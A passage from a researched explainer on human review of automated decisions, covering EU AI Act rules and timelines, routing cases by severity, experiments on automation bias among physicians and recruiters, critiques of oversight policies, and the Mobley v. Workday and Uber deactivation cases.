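None of the exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Marta's suitability score is profiling, so the retailer's software would be high-risk in the EU. Adding a recruiter would not change this, because the European Commission classifies a system by its intended purpose, which human involvement does not alter. By contrast, the rule in Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a recruiter really makes the decision.

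The developer of a system judges for itself whether an exception applies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not protect the developer if the European Commission would find that the marketing promotes them. A customer can also take on the developer's duties. If the retailer adapts a general chatbot to rank CVs, and the chatbot was not already high-risk, the retailer becomes responsible as its provider.

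#### When the EU rules apply

The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The delay was partly because developers lacked technical standards they could follow to show compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards for high-risk systems in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

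A developer that lawfully put a type and model of system on the market before the cut-off date can keep selling new copies without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. An old CV screener could therefore remain in use for years after a newer competitor has had to comply.

### Letting software approve but not refuse

A rule can require a person for only one of the two possible outcomes, so that software may approve a request alone but only a person may refuse it. In some US states, health insurers' software may approve a treatment but may not deny it without a clinician. Colorado's Act is milder, giving people a chance of human review only after an adverse outcome, on request and "to the extent commercially reasonable".

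The retailer's figures show what the rule could achieve and why a company might resist it. The software wants to reject 8,000 applicants, of whom 400 are suitable. Suppose, as before, that rejecting a suitable applicant costs £2,000 if the applicant's losses count, that a needless interview costs £200 and a review £6, and that recruiters get 5% of cases wrong. Without review, the 400 wrong rejections cost £800,000. With a recruiter reading all 8,000 files, the cost falls to £164,000:

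- £48,000 for the reviews
- £76,000 for 380 needless interviews
- £40,000 for the 20 suitable applicants whom recruiters still reject

But if the retailer counts only its own loss of £20 per suitable applicant, automatic rejection costs £8,000 and review costs £124,400. Such a retailer will not adopt the rule unless a law requires it or its customers demand it.

The rule also requires a definition of refusal. If a disabled man asks for 30 hours of home care a week and the software grants 12, the office may record an approval even though 18 hours were refused. Colorado's definition of an adverse outcome deals with this by including decisions that materially reduce or restrict a service. An organisation that lets software approve requests should likewise send a person any decision that grants less than the full request.

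Even full approval can do harm. A borrower may receive a loan that she cannot repay. A welfare office may overpay a claimant and demand the money back a year later. If software approves a childminder's licence by mistake, it puts children at risk. In these cases, the approval needs review as well.

When applicants compete for places, approving one can mean refusing another. The retailer has only 100 places, so software that filled them automatically would in effect reject everyone else before a recruiter opened a file. A one-sided rule works for interview invitations, as long as the retailer keeps enough slots for applicants whom recruiters add later.

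Human review also takes time. Applicants the software approves may hear within minutes, while those it would refuse wait for a reviewer. Some of those waiting, like Marta, are entitled to approval but have unusual records. If someone could lose their home because of the wait, the office needs a deadline for the review or an interim payment.

### Categories that are too wide or too narrow

If a company sends everything in "human resources" to a person, its recruiters will spend time checking interview slots that they could have spent reading CVs. Colorado avoids some of this by excluding routine scheduling, administrative routing and similar low-stakes work, unless it materially influences the outcome. A company can do the same by listing the actions that need human review, such as rejecting an applicant or cutting someone's pay, instead of listing departments.

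Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real". Calling them cosmetic is not quite fair to the changes for regulated products, because the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency now counts only if its failure would endanger health or safety. The criticism is stronger for listed uses such as CV screening, where developers mainly gained time and simpler paperwork. Still, the Article 6(3) exceptions already remove many minor tools from the list, and a tool that ranks applicants is hard to describe as minor.

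The EU list is too narrow in other places. It has no entry for private landlords who use software to choose tenants, although software that scores tenants' creditworthiness would fall under the lending entry. The Commission cannot add one, because *Article 7* lets it add uses only within the eight existing areas. Under the Commission's draft, the lending entry also excludes software that assesses a business owner who backs a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. But the owner could lose her savings if the company fails.

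Colorado's Act excludes advertising from its list, so software may decide who sees a vacancy without triggering a right to review. The EU list covers targeted job advertisements, but a reviewer can do little for someone who never saw the advertisement and does not know the job existed.

### Proxies for protected traits

Software can treat people differently by ethnicity or sex without using data on either. A postcode can stand in for ethnicity, and a gap in employment for motherhood. A routing rule that checks for special-category data would miss a file that contains only these proxies.

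The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "special-category data" broadly. In 2022, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could disclose such data because the name might reveal the official's sexual orientation. This broad reading is hard to apply to CVs, where names, schools and hobbies can hint at religion or ethnicity. A company that sent every CV with such a hint to a reviewer would review almost all of them, and would need another way to choose the cases that deserve most attention.

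Reviewing one file at a time is also a poor way to find a proxy. A recruiter who reads that an applicant spent two years out of work may find the rejection reasonable. Someone would have to compare hundreds of decisions to see that women with such gaps fare worse than equally qualified men.

That comparison may require data that the company avoids collecting. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added to the AI Act in 2026, allows developers and users of AI systems to process special-category data to find and correct bias. They may do so only where strictly necessary and where other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article does not require most users of AI systems to look for bias this way, so an employer that prefers not to know whether its software is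 biased can leave it untested.

### Software that decides which cases are sensitive

A rule that sends a category of cases to a person whatever their confidence scores can still fail. In a large workflow, software usually decides whether a case belongs to the category, and it can misclassify cases.

Suppose a welfare office promises that a person will decide every case that could affect somebody's benefit. It receives 10,000 messages a month, and 500 of them involve such cases. One claimant writes, "I'm staying at my sister's for now." This could be a simple change of address, or she may have joined another household and could lose her payment. If the software recognises 90% of the sensitive messages, it treats the other 50 each month as routine, and no person decides those cases.

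The office can lower the threshold for calling a message sensitive, which means more reviews, and have staff check a random sample of the messages marked routine. A stronger safeguard is to require review based on the action instead of the message. If the software has no permission to stop a payment, a person has to approve that step even when the software has misread the message. The same restriction works for an agent, even if it reaches the action in a way nobody predicted.

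Restricting an AI system's actions does not prevent harm caused by its omissions. A recruitment agent might never find a candidate's CV, or software might hide the one document that would have changed an official's mind. The European Commission's draft addresses part of this problem by assessing linked components together. A sorting tool that would qualify for an exception on its own loses it if its output helps shape an individual decision in a high-risk use. The draft applies this to agents as well.

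### Six decisions in one routing table

An organisation can combine categories with scores by first assessing how severe and how reversible an action is, then using the score only where a mistake would do little harm. The scores below are invented and show how likely the proposed action is to be right.

| Proposed action | Score | Severity | Can it be undone? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record Jonas's interview time as 10 | 55% | Low | Easily | Clerk phones him |
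| Refuse a £15 refund for a late parcel | 98% | Low | Easily | Software acts; customer can ask for a person |
| Reject Marta | 94% | High | Not once the places are full | Recruiter decides before the email goes out |
| Stop a tenant's housing benefit | 99% | High | Back pay may come after an eviction | Official decides before the payment stops |
| Approve a £30,000 loan | 96% | High if she cannot repay | With difficulty | Loan officer decides |
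| Send an ambulance | 60% | High if the caller has to wait | Yes, it can turn back | Software sends it; dispatcher checks at once |

A simple confidence threshold of 90% would change the result in four of the six cases. It would let the software reject Marta, stop the benefit and approve the loan, but hold the ambulance until a dispatcher was free. Sending an ambulance is an exception to the usual treatment of severe cases because waiting is more dangerous than acting. If the software proposed not to send one, a person would have to decide.

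Canada uses a similar approach for whole systems. The current version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* assigns each system one of four impact levels based on the duration, reversibility and context of its decisions and the risks of its data. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the safeguards for each level. Its 2024 version requires a person to make the final decision at the two highest levels. Departments must also update the assessment when a system's functions or scope change. Grading a whole system is simpler than grading each action, but a system that both books appointments and stops benefits would get a single level for two very different tasks.

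In the housing benefit case, the error argument supports such a category only up to a certain level of confidence. Suppose that wrongly stopping the benefit costs £10,000, wrongly continuing it costs £500, a review costs £20 and officials get 5% of cases wrong. If the software's confidence that the benefit should stop is 99% and well calibrated, letting it act has an expected cost of £100, compared with about £50 for review. At 99.9%, the expected cost is £10 for the software and about £45 for review, so only the entitlement argument supports sending the case to an official.

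## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The housing benefit calculation assumed that officials get 5% of cases wrong. In experiments, reviewers who could see the software's answer have often done much worse.

### Meaningful review

Meaningful review requires a reviewer with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. Neither a person's presence nor their sign-off is enough. The EDPS recounts that in 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, welfare staff were responsible for checking automated debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Liability does not guarantee review either, since a manager may have to answer for every rejection without having opened any of the files.

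This definition covers the conditions under which a reviewer works, but a reviewer who meets all of them can still miss errors. The EDPS calls oversight "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, which only a test can establish.

### The heart-sound trial

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, ran such a test with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, and they made the final decision.

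The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its answers by hand. It was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where guessing would have given 50%. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants accepted its wrong answer 42% of the time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did.

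Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their classification. This procedure, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, did not improve accuracy overall, although many expect it to keep reviewers thinking for themselves. In the last block, this group did worse than the group that saw the AI's answer first (52% compared with 65%). Their first judgements had not become less accurate over the four blocks, but they lost accuracy when they revised them. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest tentatively that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

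Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do at least no worse than the person alone. When the AI was good, participants failed the first standard by lowering its 90% accuracy to 81%. They also failed the second when the AI was bad, since they would have done better without it. Their review was still of some use, as they corrected more than half of the errors in the last block.

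This was a single laboratory task, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most software does. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) doubts that a claims assessor who approves an agent's output fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. That doubt seems plausible for tired or hurried staff, but an assessor can often check an output against other documents, which the participants could not do.

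### Meta-analyses of people working with AI

Earlier experiments found a similar pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

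Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

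Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. This is a problem for employers, who tend to buy software for tasks it does better than their staff. But in more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments divided the work in advance. A confidence threshold does divide the work and, if it works properly, sends reviewers the cases where the software is weak and they are more likely to have better judgment.

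Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. By October 2026, it covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although comparing studies cannot establish the cause.

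Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that such averages are too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In a typical study from the 2024 analysis, participants judged 30 cases in one session and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers in that analysis included such feedback. With feedback, humans and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. No experiment varied the feedback directly, so other features of the studies may explain the difference. Recruiters would also rarely find out whether a rejection was right.

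### Experiments with planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers measure it by planting errors in the machine's advice. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that received unaltered recommendations. Only half of the first group's cases contained an error, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

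Experience reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

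Other reviewers have done better. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. When working with the model, they caught most of these and made fewer errors overall. In one case, the model said a scan showed a heart abnormality that the scan report did not mention. A cardiologist can check this against the report in seconds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify, which may explain part of the difference from the heart-sound trial.

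Reviewers also reject good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Working alone, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI flagged every severe case, but the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly when they had its help. Automation bias is therefore only part of the problem. Reviewers need to tell good advice from bad, and distrusting the software in general would not help them do that.

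### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

One cause is anchoring, in which the first figure a person sees pulls their own estimate towards it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers also saw which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. When the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, the teachers' own marks were off by about 1.4 points on average. That gap was an estimated 22% larger when the suggestion was labelled as an AI's. When the fair mark was 2, making the suggestion too generous, the label made no clear difference.

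The teachers therefore deferred more to the AI when its error hurt the student. If recruiters behave the same way, an unjustified rejection like Marta's is the kind of AI error they are least likely to correct.

Reviewers who follow the software can also miss evidence against it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as either highly or hardly sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately, but they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50. Feedback did not correct their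 belief in the labels, partly because they tried the drug less often on the patients who could have disproved it. Similarly, a manager who interviews only the applicants whom the software recommends will not see evidence that it was wrong about the others.

Reviewers find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who handles 50 a day sees one error a day on average. If the software improves and the error rate falls to 0.1%, the reviewer sees one every 20 working days on average. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working.

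*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. The EDPS describes software that Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the software, but they had too many cases and little guidance. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

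That fear affects individual reviewers too. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI may be in greater danger of losing a malpractice suit. A reviewer in this position may approve a decision that she thinks is wrong. Suppose that a mistaken override causes a recruiter five times as much trouble as mistakenly agreeing with the software, and let q be her estimate of the chance that the software is wrong. Overriding is safer for her only if

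5(1 − q) < q,

which means that q must be above 5/6, or about 83%. She would let through a rejection that she considered 80% likely to be wrong.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies rely on. He argued that the policies can also do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use, and by shifting responsibility to the employee who approves its output and away from the agency that chose the system and the company that sold it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to accept the plan.

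The EDPS likewise warns against using human oversight to justify deploying a defective system. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsuitable cancer treatments in some cases. The providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many oncologists lacked the time or understanding of the system to challenge it.

One reply is that reviewers reduce the harm from bad systems. In the heart-sound trial, when all the AI's answers were wrong, reviewers corrected 58% of them, and Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when a person had checked them. Green could answer that review keeps bad systems in use. An organisation should switch off an AI that is always wrong, and Michigan should not have used its fraud detector even with review.

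The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that reviewers can be incompetent or biased, and proposes designing institutions to allow for this. The EDPS summarises his approach as "institutionalised distrust". Organisations would have to justify each system, rotate its supervisors, have several people decide together and publish the results of testing their oversight. People affected could challenge the arrangement in court. Laux's proposal is close to Green's, since both would make organisations prove that their reviewers are effective. Laux and Green differ mainly in how optimistic they are about the outcome.

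The legal scholar Nicholson Price draws a different conclusion for medicine. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants regulators to test how AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to spot-check random samples once it is in use. A system that passes the test could help patients in places with too few clinicians to supervise it. The proposal needs outcomes that someone can check, so it suits scans better than decisions about extenuating circumstances.

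Green's argument is strongest when an organisation cites human review as its reason for using a system that would fail a test on its own. It is weaker when the system has already passed and review is added. It also does little to weaken the entitlement argument, which does not depend on accuracy, though an official who merely confirms the system's output does not give the claimant a hearing.

### Judging before seeing the output

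The EDPS suggests asking operators for their own decision before showing them the system's, at least when the task is not urgent. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI. The heart-sound trial is evidence against depending on this approach, although its participants' first judgements were good and only became worse when they revised them.

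An organisation could therefore keep the first judgement and not let the reviewer revise it. If a recruiter and software are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 18% of files. If a second recruiter, also right 90% of the time, decides those files without seeing either answer, the final error rate is 2.8%, made up of the 1% of files that both got wrong and the 1.8% that the second recruiter gets wrong. Schlicker and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but Berger and colleagues note that combining independent human and AI judgements statistically is well documented to outperform either alone. The judgements have to be independent, because if both recruiters read the software's extracted record instead of Marta's CV, they will probably repeat its mistake.

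### Showing uncertainty and giving warnings

Reviewers can be shown a confidence score to direct their attention, but Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that displaying one made no significant difference on average. Better calibration may not help either. Nalisnick and colleagues describe one study in which people tended to perform better when the displayed scores were skewed, and another in which people benefited from scores whether or not they were calibrated. One theoretical explanation is that reviewers cannot use a score based only on the software's data to judge when to trust information that only they have. These findings are not evidence against using scores to decide which cases go to a reviewer.

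Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had more success with ratings from several models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a traffic light. The ratings were averaged over three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial cannot show which of the two cues helped. Averaging the ratings also depends on the models making different mistakes, which is unlikely if all three are given the same faulty record.

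Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people saw explanations without feedback (g = −0.31), and tended to do better when people got both explanations and feedback (g = 0.30). A hospital that installs "explainability dashboards", as the compliance guide *The EU AI Act* recommends, should therefore also tell clinicians which outputs turned out to be wrong.

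*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175 students, found that warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias the students adopted. The EDPS says that practising on examples of the system's failures can reduce automation bias.

### Planted errors and minimum times

Airport security tests screeners more directly. Software called Threat Image Projection adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. According to the EDPS, this keeps them attentive when real threats are rare. Neely proposes doing the same for AI oversight by planting known errors, measuring how many the reviewers catch and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer.

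For the retailer, this could mean adding 40 invented applications that the software has wrongly rejected. If recruiters rescue 20, their estimated catch rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 65%. The retailer also needs invented applications that deserved rejection, because a recruiter who overturned every rejection would catch all 40 errors. Some of the wrongly rejected applications should resemble Marta's, with planning experience that an ordinary job title doesn't reveal. If recruiters miss all of those because their screen shows only the extracted facts, the retailer should change the screen before blaming the recruiters.

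Planted errors measure whether review works, but there is less evidence that they improve review in offices and hospitals. They also take up reviewers' time, and errors that are too easy to spot make review look more effective than it is. The retailer has to remove the invented applicants before it fills any places.

A minimum reviewing time has the weakest support of these remedies. The EDPS asks organisations to allow enough time and cites research from aviation showing that time pressure can worsen automation bias. But no trial seems to have tested whether blocking the "confirm" button for two minutes makes reviewers more accurate. Participants in the heart-sound trial had no time pressure and still followed the AI. A delay also doesn't ensure that reviewers spend the time on the case. A daily limit on cases is more sensible, because it at least removes the reason to hurry.

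### Why override rates prove little

An override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change. Organisations can easily count overrides, and Colorado accepts a decision against the output as evidence of independent judgement. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This could mean that officers rarely thought about the recommendations, or that the recommendations were usually right.

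Suppose that each of four recruiters reviews the same 1,000 rejections, of which 50 are wrong:

| Recruiter | Override rate | Errors corrected | Correct rejections overturned | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Bruno | 5% | 3 | 47 | 94 |
| Carla | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Dev | 20% | 50 | 150 | 150 |

Ana and Bruno have the same override rate, but Ana removes most of the errors while Bruno nearly doubles them. Dev corrects every error the software made but introduces so many new ones that Dev ends up with the most wrong decisions. Carla overrides nothing and so corrects no errors, although a 0% override rate would be perfect if the software had made no mistakes. A manager who set a target override rate of 5% would encourage Carla to override correct decisions, as Bruno does.

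*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. This requires knowing the right answer, which a hospital may get from a biopsy. An employer would need planted cases with known answers or a second, independent review. The override rate is still useful as a warning. If it suddenly drops from 5% to zero, someone should find out whether the software improved or the reviewers stopped checking its decisions.

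### The EDPS conditions and Article 14

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues: the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, agency, and "fitting intentions". The EDPS adds organisational measures, such as enough time and regular audits. Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed for human oversight, with the degree of oversight depending on the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to suitable people. *Beyond Automation* summarises both articles.

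| Condition | EDPS | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | Operators can override the system | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, or interrupt the system |
| Information | Operators can understand and evaluate its decisions | Overseers can understand its capabilities and limits and interpret its output |
| Competence | Training and, where needed, expert knowledge | Necessary competence and training |
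| Agency | Operators need not fear consequences for overriding | Necessary authority and support |
| Intentions | Operators aim for fair decisions that respect rights | No equivalent |
| Time | Enough for each kind of decision | Not listed separately |
| Proof that review works | Regular external audits of how operators use the system | No required catch rate |

The condition on intentions addresses a problem that better screens and training cannot solve. Robodebt's staff had the power to stop a wrong notice, but meeting their targets gave them a reason not to. In an EU experiment with 1,400 professionals in lending and human resources, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An employer could meet the Act's conditions on competence and authority and still pay its reviewers by the number of files they close.

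Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias and requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of it. But awareness may not be enough to prevent it. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and how to question its output, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

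## Hiring, promotion and dismissal

The physicians in these experiments saw every case. A recruiter often doesn't open the applications that the software rejected, whereas a manager who dismisses an employee may have worked with that person for years. The chance that someone notices a software error therefore depends on the stage at which it occurs.

| Stage | What software may do | Who could notice a mistake |
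|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Choose who sees the vacancy | Hardly anyone |
| Screening | Score, rank or remove applicants | Usually nobody, since the applicant sees only a rejection |
| Interview | Ask the questions or assess the answers | The applicant, or a recruiter who checks the recording |
| Daily management | Assign shifts and rate performance | The worker, often after some weeks |
| Promotion | Suggest candidates for a post | A manager who knows the employee's work |
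| Dismissal | Flag misconduct or lock an account | The worker, immediately |

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes "asynchronous" interviews, in which applicants submit answers through an online platform without an interviewer present, and AI often assesses the answers.

After hiring, software can take over parts of a manager's job, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. The OECD calls this algorithmic management, according to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026). In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised couriers who missed work, as Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) recount in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The system applied the same rule to everyone, reducing couriers' access to shifts even if they had been ill or on strike.

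Screening is the least visible stage of hiring, because an employer sees only how the people it hired turn out. If Marta's retailer retrains the software on the results of its 100 trainees, the new data will include nobody the old version rejected, so retraining cannot correct the way the software misreads hospital jobs.

Being passed over for promotion can be just as hard to notice if software draws up the list of candidates, since an employee it leaves out may not know there was a vacancy. But the employer already knows these people, and if 30 of them are eligible for a post, a manager can read all their records in an afternoon.

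### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California shows how hard it is for applicants to prove what happened during screening. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, which sells software that employers use to handle applications. He alleges that its screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him, as Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*. He claims discrimination under US laws on age, race and disability.

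On 16 May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally let the age discrimination claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) go ahead as a collective action, which people must choose to join. More than 15,000 have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court allowed lawyers to notify possible members but did not find that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

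On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday says it is a software vendor that made none of the decisions, because recruiters and hiring managers at each employer chose whom to reject. It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective. It adds that plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

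That comparison is weaker than it seems, because most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no reply. The plaintiffs would report both outcomes from both groups of employers even if the features had harmed some plaintiffs. Comparing rejection rates among similar applicants would provide better evidence. Workday has a stronger argument that people must show that the software scored them. But applicants cannot see whether it did, and only the employers and Workday could have kept a record. A log of which applications the software scored and which ones a recruiter opened would do much to settle both that question and Workday's claim that the recruiters decided.

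Workday has lost most of this year's rulings in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, which Law360 lists by date. In June, the judge refused to remove the claims under California law. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law. These claims allege that a practice disproportionately harms older people, whether or not anyone intended it to. The question may return on appeal because two federal appeals courts have held that applicants cannot bring such claims under that law, as HR Dive notes. Workday won an important ruling in June that attorney-client privilege protects its bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs have to look for bias without that data. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained did not include it.

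The judge will hear both of Workday's November motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

Drivers notice a deactivation immediately because the app stops giving them work. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, filed a collective complaint about Uber with the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The complaint, which the group extended in 2021, represented 171 drivers. It concerned how Uber informed drivers, how it transferred their data outside the EU, and how its systems disconnected them from the platform, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

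The authority examined incidents from 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. The systems also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions. It concluded that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them.

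On 17 August 2026, the authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million over the information Uber gave drivers and €290 million over data transfers. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said of the suspended drivers that "from one moment to the next they no longer had any income," in a statement quoted in Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

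Uber called the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. It said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021, as evidence that few drivers were affected. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports that Uber's current policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension.

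Uber has appealed, and there is no final court decision yet, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, also says Uber has stopped the violations.

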